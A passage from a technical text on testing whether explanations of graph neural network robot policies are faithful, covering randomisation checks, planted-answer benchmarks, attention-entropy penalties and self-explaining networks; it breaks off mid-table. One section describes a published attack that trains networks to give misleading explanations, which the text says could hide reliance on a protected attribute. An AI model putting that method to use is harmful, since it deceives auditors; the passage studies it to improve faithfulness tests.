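The nearest-pedestrian display fails this check. A random ranking of pedestrians passes it, and so does sorting by attention, because new weights change the attention. Passing therefore doesn't rule out the mistake about pedestrian A. The check also needs many scenes and several sets of random weights, since two unrelated rankings of three entities put the same entity first one time in three.

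A better result on this check doesn't always mean a better explainer. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), which didn't use graphs, randomised only the last layer of a network and correlated each explainer's rankings before and after. The correlation was 0.11 for Shapley values, 0.30 for both gradients and integrated gradients, and 0.49 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did worst even though it directly measures how the output changes when a feature is removed.

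One explanation, from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), is that randomising the top layers changes some activity in the network only slightly, so explanations with little noise should stay partly the same. For example, if the first layer of a crowd policy turns a parked cart's features into a vector close to zero, the cart will matter little whatever the last layer does, so it should still rank low. The paper also shows that explanations can score well on this check because they contain random noise. The check is therefore useful for rejecting explainers whose rankings hardly change, but not for comparing the rest.

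Randomised networks can also produce explanations that resemble each other, for example because large inputs get large scores whatever the weights are. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this in a graph network that forecasts the weather. The researchers randomised all the weights with five seeds. They used integrated gradients to explain forecasts for Hurricane Laura, 50 randomly chosen predictions and the 50 with the largest errors, with a limit on how many came from one type of variable. They compared the trained network's explanations with those of the randomised networks, the randomised networks' explanations with each other, and both kinds with the raw input.

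The trained network's explanations resembled the randomised ones less than the randomised ones resembled each other. Its maps of important locations barely correlated with the input. Its ranking of weather variables correlated somewhat with their magnitudes, so randomisation alone could not rule out that the explainer simply favoured large inputs. Lucatelli and colleagues therefore removed variables one at a time and found that the importance scores predicted the change in the forecast better than magnitude did.

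This combination of tests is a good model for robot policies, but it may favour integrated gradients. Lucatelli and colleagues removed a variable by setting it to its average in the training data, and their baseline for integrated gradients was also an average state. Di Mauro and colleagues found that a ranking tends to score better on a test that uses the kind of removal the ranking was built for.

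### Comparing explainers

If two explainers measure the same thing but rank different pedestrians first, at least one is wrong. Deleting pedestrian A and zeroing A's message measure different things, so a disagreement between those two methods isn't evidence against either.

Agreement between methods can also be misleading, because different methods can amount to the same calculation. In the stop-or-go example, this is why attention and saliency both favour pedestrian A, and why Input × Gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and zeroing all favour B. Agreement among the last three is therefore not additional evidence for B.

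### Landmarks in an office

Bissessur and colleagues combined repeated runs, a comparison of explainers and removal tests in their study of robot localisation. Their data came from uHumans2, a set of simulated indoor environments. The office graph has about 1,300 nodes for places where the robot could be and 110 for objects: 35 computers, 28 chairs, 15 trash cans, 13 plants, 11 couches and 8 paintings. Edges join places that the robot can travel between, and join each place to the objects visible from it. An object's only feature is its class, so the network must recognise a place from the kinds of object around it and the pattern of edges.

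The network has two message-passing layers that sum their messages, followed by a GATv2 layer with three heads. Bissessur and colleagues trained it to give the same place similar vectors in two versions of the office, with some objects moved. In testing, the nearest match was correct 18% of the time, and the nearest ten included a correct match 86% of the time. Counting the objects of each class instead gave 9% and 51%.

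When they removed a class, they divided the fall in PR-AUC by the class's frequency. PR-AUC measures how well the network separates correct matches from incorrect ones. They also applied saliency, integrated gradients, attention weights and Shapley values estimated by sampling. For each explainer, they measured how far the distribution of importance scores shifted when a class was removed, and divided this shift by the class's frequency.

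The table gives the leading class in each of three runs. The last column gives the average Spearman correlation, calculated from the published rankings, between an explainer's order of the six classes and the removal order in the same run. Computers are assumed to have come last in the second removal run, where the published table lists couches twice.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Rank correlation with removal |
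|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class removal | Trash can | Trash can | Trash can | – |
| Integrated gradients | Trash can | Trash can | Trash can | 0.50 |
| Attention | Couch | Couch | Couch | 0.77 |
| Saliency | Plant | Plant | Plant | 0.16 |
| Shapley sampling | Couch | Couch | Computer | 0.30 |

Attention ranked all six classes in the same order in every run, but the class it ranked first was never the one whose removal did the most damage. Saliency consistently ranked a different class first. At most one of trash can, couch and plant can be the most important class in the same sense, so consistency across runs doesn't establish faithfulness.

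Bissessur and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and attention are the most reliable of the four methods. Integrated gradients had the best combined scores in their necessity and sufficiency tests on the first run. Attention came second when the explanation contained few nodes but did worse when it contained more. The rank correlations give their conclusion some support, since these two methods match the removal order best on average. But a random order of six classes reaches a correlation of 0.77 or more about one time in twenty, and integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.14 in the first run.

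The two recommended methods also disagree. Attention ranks couches first, while integrated gradients ranks them fifth in one run and fourth in the other two. An engineer who wanted to know which furniture to leave in place would get conflicting advice. The study is therefore a reason to try these methods before saliency or Shapley sampling in a similar system, but not to trust the order either one produces.

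Class removal measures localisation performance, but the explainers score objects' influence on the similarity between vectors, so the removal results can't serve as known answers for the rankings either. The necessity and sufficiency tests measure similarity, but they use unsigned changes, which don't distinguish helpful objects from harmful ones.

Dividing by frequency also raises the scores of rare objects relative to common ones. If removing all the paintings did as much damage as removing all the computers, paintings would score 35/8, or about 4.4, times as high. This accounts for part of the reported tendency for rare objects to matter more, but not all of it, because integrated gradients ranked the rare paintings last. Bissessur and colleagues also defend attention by showing that its shift for each class correlates positively with the fall in performance. But they divide both quantities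 by the same frequency, so some correlation could appear even if the original quantities were unrelated.

### Attention and position errors in lidar data

An earlier paper, *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models* (Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze, 2023), also validates attention by comparing its shifts with changes in performance. It studies SEM-GAT, a network that estimates how far a vehicle has moved and turned between two scans from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The network's nodes are points in the scans, labelled as parts of objects such as poles, pavements or cars. Some edges join a point in the first scan to a point in the second that may be the same physical spot. SEM-GAT gives each of these candidate pairs an attention weight, and a standard alignment calculation uses the weights to find the movement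 that best fits the pairs.

Panagiotaki and colleagues ranked the classes by average attention in 11 driving sequences. Poles or pavements came first in ten of them, and fences came first on a motorway. They then masked the highest-ranked classes, either by removing the points from the input or by setting the attention weights of their pairs to zero in the last layer. They measured the shift in attention with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the weights before masking (b) and after masking (a) with their average (m):

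JSD = √( [KL(b ‖ m) + KL(a ‖ m)] / 2 )

They compared this distance with the change in the error of the estimated movement, which they calculated by adding the change in rotation error in degrees to the change in position error in metres. They report a "strong linear correlation" for single classes, without a coefficient, although one sequence didn't follow the pattern. They conclude that attention weights are valid indicators of importance.

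Some of this correlation is built in, because the alignment step uses the attention weights directly. Once the candidate pairs are fixed, the weights determine how much each pair counts, so setting a large weight to zero changes the calculation whether or not the network learned anything sensible about poles. In a crowd policy, by contrast, attention multiplies message vectors, and further layers process the result.

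However, the correlation isn't entirely automatic. Suppose the vehicle moves in a straight line, so the alignment reduces to a weighted average of the movement given by each pair. Three pairs give 1.00 m and have weights of 0.3 each, and a fourth gives 1.40 m with a weight of 0.1. The estimate is 1.04 m. Removing one of the first three pairs changes it by 0.017 m, to 1.057 m, while removing the fourth changes it by 0.04 m, to 1.00 m. The fourth pair has a third of the weight but more than twice the effect because its value differs from the others. The measured correlation therefore reflects the data as well as the arithmetic, but it is much less informative than it would be if attention had no direct role in the output.

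Masking can also change the output without changing the size of the error, for example by moving an estimate from 2 cm too short to 2 cm too long. Panagiotaki and colleagues found no clear order among the single classes and attribute this to similar attention scores. Their results support using attention to identify a group of important classes in SEM-GAT, but not to decide which of them matters most.

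### Planting an answer

A planted-answer benchmark trains a network on data whose labels follow a known rule, then checks whether an explainer recovers the part of the graph that the rule uses. In a common version, each graph contains either a house (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring of five nodes, attached to a random graph. The network has to identify which pattern is present, and the correct explanation is the nodes of that pattern. Shin and colleagues also used a planted answer when they tested GATT on the infection task, where the correct explanation is the infection path.

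This type of test can show that an explainer fails even on a simple problem. The right answer can contain many nodes, and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that leading explainers failed on graphs with large planted answers. A robot's decision to wait because of the combined movement of eight people would be similarly difficult to explain.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that the planted answer explains the label, while an explainer is supposed to explain the network. If the network gets the labels right in another way, a faithful explainer should not return the planted answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several ways such tests can go wrong.

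A network's bias can make a benchmark's expected answer wrong. To distinguish pattern A from pattern B, a network can learn to detect only B and answer "A" by default. Pattern A is then not the reason for that answer, and an explainer that names it is wrong. The stop-or-go network has such a default. With only pedestrian A in the corridor, A's message contributes 0.1 and the bias −0.3, so the score is −0.2 and the robot drives on because of the bias. Pedestrian A's message slightly favours stopping, so a benchmark that listed pedestrian A as the reason for driving on would penalise every faithful explainer.

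Conversely, a method may find the planted answer without using the network at all, for example if the answer always lies next to the node being explained. *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that personalised PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks. This method runs a random walk that keeps returning to a starting node, and ranks nodes by how often the walk visits them. It uses the graph's links but not the trained network's weights, so randomising those weights would not change its ranking. Gradient-based methods did better on tasks with complex graph structure.

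A badly trained network causes a third kind of error, since an explainer can't recover a rule the network never learned. High accuracy reduces this risk, but it doesn't show that the network used the intended rule.

### A second route to the right label

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that average degree, the average number of edges at each node, separates the classes in three of four planted-pattern datasets. A network can therefore classify every graph in those three correctly without detecting the planted patterns. In the house-or-ring dataset, a house has five nodes and six edges, while a ring has five nodes and five edges, so the average degree is 2.08 in every graph with a house and exactly 2 in every graph with a ring. The other two are a dataset with and without a grid, and one that combines grids and houses. Average degree doesn't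 separate the classes in the fourth dataset, where the correct class depends on the colour of the house.

They trained three kinds of network: GIN, GC (another convolutional network) and GESN, whose message-passing weights are random and never trained. All three reached 100% accuracy. They then compared explanations with the planted pattern and with an alternative answer, the nodes with more than three links. Each score below is the probability that a node in the answer ranks above a node outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. CAM is an explainer for networks whose output is a sum of contributions from the nodes.

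| Task | Network | Explainer | Match with planted pattern | Match with well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or ring | GIN | Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| House or ring | GESN | Integrated gradients | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| Grid or no grid | GC | CAM | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| Grid or no grid | GESN | CAM | 0.806 | 1.000 |
| Grid or no grid | GIN | CAM | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| Grid or no grid | GIN | Integrated gradients | 0.863 | 1.000 |

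Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN used average degree, while the other networks tended to use the planted patterns. If so, a benchmark that scored integrated gradients at 0.776 on GESN would be marking down a correct explanation.

The average degrees show that a second route exists. The evidence about which network used it is weaker, because it comes from the explainers that the benchmark is supposed to test. In the last two rows, the CAM results suggest that GIN detected the grid, while the integrated gradients results suggest that it used well-connected nodes. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute such differences to the uninformative node features in these datasets, which may lead gradient methods to favour nodes with many links.

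The engineer can avoid this circularity with a more direct test, which is to take a graph with a ring and add one edge outside the ring. This raises the average degree to 2.08 without creating a house. If the network now outputs "house", it relies on the number of edges. As a related safeguard, *GInX-Eval* scores the planted answer as if an explainer had produced it, alongside random and inverted answers. If the planted answer scores no better than a random one, there is little reason to reward explainers for finding it.

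Planted answers aren't always misleading. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared explainers on three datasets and found that planted-answer scores ranked the explainers in a similar order to tests of necessity and sufficiency, as we would expect if the networks used the planted patterns. But one of the datasets was Tree-Cycles, where Zheng and colleagues found that plain necessity ranked damaged explanations badly, so the agreement may depend on the network and the exact measure. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) makes the graphs more realistic by using real molecules with known reasons for each label, and it also finds limitations in current explainers. Faber and colleagues' objection still applies, since a network can predict a molecule's label from something other than the known reason.

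### A planted answer for a robot

Lin and colleagues' block-stacking policy comes close to a planted-answer test on a robot, because the program that generated its demonstrations uses only height and whether a goal is full. When the explanation for the gated network highlighted the y-coordinate instead, they blamed the network rather than the explainer. The network's poor results on several stacks support this, because a policy that used the program's rule should have done better.

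An engineer could build a similar test for crowds. In a simulator, one person in each scene gets a marker that is independent of their position, speed and place in the list, and the engineer trains the robot to stop if and only if the marked person is within two metres. Unmarked people come equally close, so proximity alone doesn't determine the correct action. Before testing any explainer, the engineer checks that the network uses the marker. The trained robot should drive on when the marker is moved to someone more than two metres away, and stop when it is moved to someone else within two metres. The explainer should identify the marked person whenever the robot stops. When the robot drives on, there may be nobody to identify, because driving on may be the default.

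Writing the weights by hand, as in the stop-or-go example, removes any doubt about what the network computes. But hand-written networks may lack the redundancy and mixed messages that make trained ones hard to explain. The marker task shares this limitation to a lesser degree, since an explainer that finds a single marked person may still fail on a deployed policy that combines the speeds and headings of everyone in the corridor.

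## Training policies to select the entities they use

If a policy spreads its attention thinly over ten people, no explainer can describe its decision well with a short list of entities. An engineer who still controls the training can change the policy instead, either by adding a penalty that pushes its attention towards a few entities or by making it select a few entities first and then act on those alone.

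### Concentrating attention

Kailas and colleagues add the entropy of the attention weights to the training loss:

H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

Loss = L + λH(α)

Here L is the ordinary loss of the reinforcement-learning method, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Entropy is highest when all neighbours have equal weights and zero when one neighbour has all the weight. In the stop-or-go example, the entropy is 0.90, compared with 1.10 for three equal weights.

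The entropy penalty is zero whether pedestrian A or pedestrian B gets a weight of 1. With all the weight on A, the score is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and the robot drives on, while with all the weight on B, the score is 1.7 and the robot stops. Only the task reward can push the policy towards B. By contrast, training attention on human gaze gives the weights a target that people find plausible.

Concentrated attention should make a ranking by weight more faithful, because an entity with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to the weighted sum. If one entity has all the weight, it ranks first both by attention weight and by weight times message, unless its message is zero. But that entity may be the robot itself, because each robot is among its own neighbours, so attention can have zero entropy even when the robot gives its teammates no weight.

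Their theoretical argument compares the explanation with what it leaves out. If the explanation keeps each edge with strength αᵢⱼ, the remainder keeps it with strength 1 − αᵢⱼ, and the distance between the two is

D = Σᵢⱼ |αᵢⱼ − (1 − αᵢⱼ)| = Σᵢⱼ |2αᵢⱼ − 1|

For a team of N robots, equal attention weights give the smallest possible distance, N² − 2N (15 for five robots), and putting all of each robot's attention on one neighbour gives N² (25 for five robots). Kailas and colleagues conclude that lowering the entropy increases the distance, and they hypothesise that a larger distance makes the explanation both more necessary and more sufficient.

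The first step holds only at the extremes. For one robot with N neighbours, including itself, the distance stays at N − 2 until one weight exceeds a half. Weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 therefore give a distance of 3, the same as five equal weights, although their entropy is much lower (0.69 instead of 1.61). Weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a higher entropy (1.23) than the 0.5, 0.5 case, but also a larger distance (3.4). Kailas and colleagues penalise entropy rather than training on the distance directly because, they note, the distance is flat near equal weights. The second step is harder to justify, because the distance depends only on the weights and would be the same if every message were zero.

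### Three tasks for blind robots

Kailas and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated teams of three, four and five robots. The robots can't sense one another, so they have to communicate to do the tasks. In blind navigation, each robot knows its own position, velocity and goal, and must reach the goal without colliding. In blind passage, a team crosses a narrow gap in a wall and gets back into formation on the other side. In blind discovery, the robots search for a landmark, and at least two of them must reach it at the same time. Every policy has a single GATv2 attention layer, and every robot is linked to every other.

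They applied GraphMask, GNNExplainer and AttentionExplainer, which returns the attention weights, using 50 simulated runs for each setting. Without the penalty, GNNExplainer had the best difference between necessity and the sufficiency gap, followed by AttentionExplainer and then GraphMask. With the penalty, AttentionExplainer had the best difference for every task and team size. It also did better than GNNExplainer on KL-based unfaithfulness in all nine settings. Without the penalty, it was slightly better in five and slightly worse in four.

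The other two explainers gained less. GraphMask's edges became more sufficient but less necessary, so the difference hardly changed, and GNNExplainer's results were mixed. Kailas and colleagues attribute GraphMask's poor results to its yes-or-no masks, which can't represent a weak influence.

Part of the improvement for attention may come from how the test uses the weights. Suppose the software multiplies each message by its mask value after the softmax. An explanation made of attention weights then multiplies each message by its weight twice. In the stop-or-go example, the "kept" explanation gives

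(0.36 × 0.1) + (0.09 × 2.0) + (0.01 × −1.0) − 0.3 = −0.094

so the robot drives on, while the remainder gives 0.054 and the robot stops. The explanation does badly on both tests, mainly because squaring the weights shrinks B's message. If one entity has a weight of 1, squaring changes nothing and the sufficiency gap is exactly zero, whichever entity it is. Necessity remains informative, because it still depends on the size of that entity's message. An engineer could check the result by deleting the top-ranked robot outright and keeping the sign of the change, since Kailas and colleagues measure only its absolute size.

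### The cost in performance

Kailas and colleagues report "little to no degradation in task performance" in the short version of their study, but the full results are less uniform. Each cell below gives the average without the penalty, then with it. In navigation and passage, the success rate is the share of robots that reach their goals.

| Task and team size | Reward | Success rate | Runs without robots colliding | Steps to finish |
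|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 5 | 4.75 → 4.64 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 201 → 176 |
| Passage, 3 | 54.5 → 55.6 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.30 → 0.69 | 45 → 49 |
| Passage, 4 | 44.5 → 32.1 | 0.69 → 1.0 | 0.58 → 0.32 | 120 → 120 |
| Passage, 5 | 37.9 → 33.2 | 0.91 → 0.99 | 0.11 → 0.22 | 85 → 100 |
| Discovery, 4 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 0.95 | – | 95 → 135 |

With four robots in the passage, the penalty lowered the reward by 28% and more runs included a collision between robots, although every robot reached its goal with the penalty. If each average covers 50 runs, the fall in reward is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance variation between runs. The four-robot discovery team took 42% longer with the penalty, but the times vary so much that this difference is weaker evidence. The five-robot navigation team did better with the penalty in most respects. "Little to no degradation"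 fairly describes the success rates but not the collisions, which an operator of real robots would care about at least as much. Repeated runs of the same policy also don't measure how much the results might change after retraining with a new seed.

### Larger teams and deeper networks

Attention's advantage shrank when Kailas and colleagues ran navigation policies trained with three or four robots on teams with up to three more. GNNExplainer then did about as well as attention, and which of the two did better varied. Kailas and colleagues suggest that the penalty's effect carries over only partly to team sizes not seen in training. A robot moving through a crowd faces the same difficulty whenever the corridor is busier than its training scenes.

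Crowds also raise a problem that may not appear in small teams. If two pedestrians together block a corridor that neither would block alone, the policy needs to attend to both, but a strong penalty discourages it from dividing its attention. Several attention heads could each concentrate on a different person, but the engineer would then have to combine several rankings.

In a deeper network, the top-ranked entity may only pass on information about another entity. Concentrated attention would make the source of that information easy to trace, because only one path would have a large weight. Kailas and colleagues' policies have one layer, so their results don't show whether the penalty has this effect in deeper networks.

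It also matters that these robots get information about their teammates only through the graph, because cutting an edge then removes the information completely. A robot that also feeds camera images into its final layers could react to a person whose attention weight is zero.

### Selecting before predicting

Because a softmax never gives an entity a weight of exactly zero, even a very low-ranked pedestrian has some influence on the robot. A self-explaining GNN can remove the pedestrian altogether. It consists of an extractor e, which selects part of the graph, and a predictor g, which receives only that part:

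f(G) = g(e(G))

Training adjusts both together, so selected parts of a graph are not out-of-distribution inputs for the predictor.

A well-known example is Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, developed for classifying graphs such as molecules. It works in four steps:

1. A GNN computes a vector for every node of the full graph.
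2. For each edge, a small network turns the vectors at its two ends into a probability p between 0 and 1.
3. During training, the software keeps each edge at random with its probability p.
4. The same GNN runs again on the sampled graph and predicts the label.

The training loss has two parts:

Loss = −log P(Y | G_S) + β Σ [ p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ]

Y is the correct label, G_S is the sampled graph, and the sum runs over all edges. The first part rewards correct predictions. The second is a KL divergence, weighted by β, that pulls every p towards a fixed value r, usually 0.7. With r = 0.7, an edge's divergence is 0 at p = 0.7 and 0.36 at p = 1, so training raises p to 1 only if randomly dropping that edge would harm the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. The final ranking orders the edges by p.

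An edge that GSAT ranks low can therefore still be present. Irrelevant edges stay in about seven out of ten samples, and dropping an edge every time would incur a penalty of 1.20, more than keeping it would. GSAT limits how reliably information gets through rather than the number of edges. Miao and colleagues prefer this because the relevant part of a graph can vary in size, as can the group of people that makes a robot stop.

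They scored the rankings against known patterns by the probability that an edge in the pattern ranks above one outside it. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted into graphs, GSAT scored 0.83 and GraphMask, the best of the other methods, scored 0.73. On the house-or-ring task, the scores were 0.99 and 0.93. Accuracy on the digits was 96.2% with GSAT and 95.7% for the same kind of GNN without it, so selection didn't reduce accuracy there. As in other tests against known patterns, the network may not have used those patterns.

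Miao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the part of the graph that determines the label is an optimal choice for the objective behind GSAT. One condition is that the label and this part determine each other, apart from independent noise. A robot's decision rarely meets this condition. Many arrangements of people lead to "stop", so the decision can't determine the arrangement. The proof also doesn't establish that this part is the only optimal choice.

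### A robot that prunes its scene graph

GSAT drops edges but keeps nodes, so an entity without edges can still affect an output that averages over all nodes. *SIR* (Mattes, Schwab and colleagues) removes whole nodes before any message passing. Its policy controls a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The graph has one node for each object in the camera image, including the parts of the robot, and every node has an edge to every other. A node's features are the coordinates of the object's bounding box and a vector computed from the image inside that box.

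A transformer, which receives the instruction as well as the nodes, gives each node a score. The software keeps the k highest-scoring nodes and sets the weights of the others to zero. Each edge's weight is the product of the weights of its two nodes, so nothing travels from a removed node to a kept one. After two GATv2 layers, the scene becomes

scene vector = Σ wₙxₙ / (number of kept nodes)

where wₙ is a node's weight and xₙ is its final vector. A separate network turns this vector and the instruction into the next ten actions.

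The engineer chooses k for each task based on how many objects are relevant. Training also includes a term that raises the scores of objects relevant to the instruction, and another that spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1. Mattes and colleagues call the complete method SIR. They also tested a version called TopK, which lacks the task-specific k and the guidance about relevant objects.

| Policy | Average success, 24 tasks | With extra distracting objects |
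|---|---|---|
| Camera image, no graph | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| Full graph | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| TopK | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| SIR | 19.5% | 19.2% |

Each figure averages two training runs with 100 attempts per task. Removing nodes at random gave a success rate of only 5.5%, so the learned selection matters. But all the policies fail in most attempts, and in the eight pick-and-place tasks none succeeds more than about 1% of the time. On a second benchmark, CALVIN, the image policy completed 1.5 tasks in a row on average and TopK completed 1.4. The graphs in the table were built from the simulator's exact object outlines. When a detector supplied the objects instead, the success rate of a comparable full-graph policy fell from 15.9% to 12.5%.

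SIR can drop the very object that the robot must act on. When the task was to close a single door, on either a cabinet or a microwave, SIR kept the arm and the gripper in almost every scene, but kept the cabinet in only 2% of the scenes that contained one and the microwave in 10%. It still succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 60% for TopK, which usually kept both objects. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the door's position hardly varies in the data, so the policy has learned a fixed movement that depends only on the robot's gripper.

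That may be right, but the selection alone doesn't prove it. The box around the arm or gripper can include part of the door behind it, so a "gripper" node may contain door pixels. Each kept node also has a weight between 0 and 1, computed by a transformer that receives all the nodes. If the transformer mixes their information, as transformers usually do, the gripper's weight could depend on where the door is. An engineer can test this by moving the door in the simulator without moving the robot. If the policy makes the same movement and misses, Mattes and colleagues are right. If the movement follows the door, information about the door reached the policy by another route.

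A sensible selection can be equally uninformative. In the task of moving an object from the counter to the sink, SIR nearly always kept the arm, gripper, counter and sink, and usually kept the object, yet it never succeeded. The guidance term teaches the extractor to select relevant objects, so their presence doesn't show that the policy used them well, or at all.

### Penalties that kept everything or nothing

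Mattes and colleagues first tried standard ways to make the selection small. According to the supplement to *SIR*, methods based on the same information principle as GSAT, and penalties on the number or size of the node weights, kept either all the nodes or none. The supplement attributes this to data in which the positions of objects are strongly correlated or don't matter for the task. No node is then much more useful than another, so training doesn't favour any of them. Yes-or-no selection also makes the optimisation harder.

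This explanation is plausible, although a badly chosen penalty strength can produce the same two outcomes. Keeping exactly k nodes avoids both, but the policy must then select k entities even when it needs fewer, so some of them may be arbitrary. The supplement reports that in several tasks the arm and gripper were the only nodes that both training runs consistently kept. For opening a single door, for example, one TopK run often chose the wall and the other a window. According to the supplement, this variation suggests bias in the data when the policy performs well, and a possible failure to learn when it performs badly.

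### When the choice carries the answer

Selecting entities doesn't guarantee that the predictor uses only information about them. If selection happens after a layer of message passing, a policy could keep only pedestrian B and still react to pedestrian D, because B has already received D's message. SIR avoids this by selecting before message passing. But in SIR, as in GSAT, the extractor takes the whole graph as input, so its choice of what to keep can itself give the predictor information about what was removed.

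*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple task in which this happens. The label is whether a graph has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The predictor only has to learn that violet means "more blue". The model then labels every graph correctly, but the node given as the explanation is always irrelevant to the label.

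A robot could do the same if every corridor contained a charging dock and a fire extinguisher. The extractor would use the pedestrians to determine whether to stop, then select the extinguisher for "stop" and the dock for "drive on". When the robot stopped, the log would correctly show that the predictor received only the extinguisher, but the explanation "the robot stopped because of the fire extinguisher" would be false.

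Azzolin and colleagues call such a set of ever-present nodes, one for each possible answer, an anchor set. They prove that this kind of coding achieves the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT and four other self-explaining designs if an anchor set exists, the labels follow a fixed rule, and the extractor makes clear-cut selections. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't rule it out. Favoring small selections may even encourage it, because one node is enough to encode the answer.

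They also showed that someone can deliberately train a network to do this. Their attack adds a loss term that rewards the extractor for selecting a chosen irrelevant pattern for each class, such as background pixels when classifying digits or punctuation marks when classifying the sentiment of sentences. They attacked three designs on four datasets, with five training runs each. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the extractor's selections matched the chosen patterns with an F1 score above 92% (100% is a perfect match), counting only correctly classified graphs. Under the attack, GSAT's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.8% on digits and from 84.0% to 82.6% on sentences. A company could use this method to hide a network's reliance on a protected attribute.

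### Faithfulness tests on known bad explanations

The attacked networks are useful tests because their explanations are known to be unfaithful. Azzolin and colleagues checked how often each measure rejects these explanations. For sufficiency, they altered the part of the graph outside the explanation in up to 50 ways, and rejected the explanation if the network's answer ever changed. The table gives the percentage of explanations rejected for attacked GSAT networks, and higher is better.

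| Dataset | Plain sufficiency | Robust sufficiency | Plain necessity | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 11 | 15 | 49 |
| Digits | 65 | 99 | 38 | 100 |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 21 | 70 | 5 | 94 |
| Sentences | 51 | 14 | 19 | 62 |

The coloured nodes show how a plain sufficiency test can fail. If the test keeps only the green node, the extractor counts zero red and zero blue nodes. Its rule treats a tie as "green", so the answer stays the same and the explanation passes. The test must also rerun the extractor on the altered graph. Running only the predictor on the selected part would always reproduce the answer, because the network got its original answer the same way.

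Azzolin and colleagues' extension sufficiency test (EST) checks graphs of many sizes between the explanation and the full graph. One such graph might keep the green and violet nodes and one blue node, which would change the answer to "more blue". Trying more graphs raised the rejection rate to about 65% in one of their tests. EST can wrongly reject a faithful explanation when the network responds unreliably to an altered graph, but Azzolin and colleagues accept this in order to miss fewer unfaithful explanations. EST also can't detect irrelevant entities in an explanation that includes everything relevant, such as the whole graph.

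### Failures without an attack

The theorem shows that a misleading solution exists, but ordinary training may not find it. So Azzolin and colleagues trained the same designs normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. The results depended on the network and the data. SMGNN in the table is another self-explaining design.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Typical selection |
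|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes, SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Sentences, SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Sentences, GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

So the failure isn't inevitable, but neither good accuracy nor the choice of design rules it out. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) had already found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) also tested two designs that learn typical patterns for each class. They masked the patterns rated as important in the explanations and concluded that neither design gives faithful explanations of a whole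 class.

Robot scenes can meet the anchor set requirement even though corridors don't all contain the same objects, because the robot's own node is in every scene, and often its goal is too. Azzolin and colleagues also extend the theorem to groups of interchangeable nodes and to larger patterns. A policy that outputs a continuous velocity would need more than two code words, which the weights of the kept nodes can provide if they vary continuously. None of these experiments used a robot policy, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

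### Closing the hidden routes

One way to prevent this coding is to restrict the extractor's input. Suppose that, before message passing, the extractor scores each pedestrian using only that pedestrian's features and the robot's own state, and keeps everyone above a fixed threshold with a weight of exactly 1. Deleting a pedestrian below the threshold then doesn't change who else is selected, so the output stays exactly the same. Every graph between the selected part and the full graph therefore gives the same decision, and EST can never reject the explanation. If the extractor instead kept a fixed number of pedestrians, deleting a dropped pedestrian still wouldn't change the selection, but deleting a kept one would let another in, which complicates tests of necessity.

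The guarantee covers only sufficiency. An extractor that keeps everybody also satisfies it, so training still needs a penalty on the number of people kept. Because the extractor processes each person separately, it can't drop someone who is irrelevant only because another person is standing in between, so its explanations will tend to be longer than those of an extractor that receives the whole scene.

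Some decisions have no short faithful list of entities under any design. If a robot compares the numbers of people approaching and leaving, for example, an extractor that can't count has to keep them all. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that faithful explanations can be prohibitively large, and proves that on some tasks the smallest part of a graph that gives the right answer has no faithfulness at all. It proposes combining a self-explaining GNN with a second channel that learns readable rules. The model learns during training how much to rely on each. In the paper's experiments, even a simple version recovered short rules and matched or exceeded the accuracy of common self-explaining networks. A rule such as "wait if more people are approaching than leaving" would explain the robot's decision without ranking the people.

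## Wording the explanation

Even if a policy selects only a few entities, it is easy to describe them in a way that goes beyond what the scores support. An attention weight can justify "the network gave most weight to pedestrian A" but not "the robot stopped because of pedestrian A", which is a claim about what would have changed the decision.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The table lists five common wordings, the evidence each needs, and whether it is true of each entity in the stop-or-go example. X stands for the entity, and the tests use deletion unless otherwise noted.

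| Sentence | Evidence needed | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B | Cart C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
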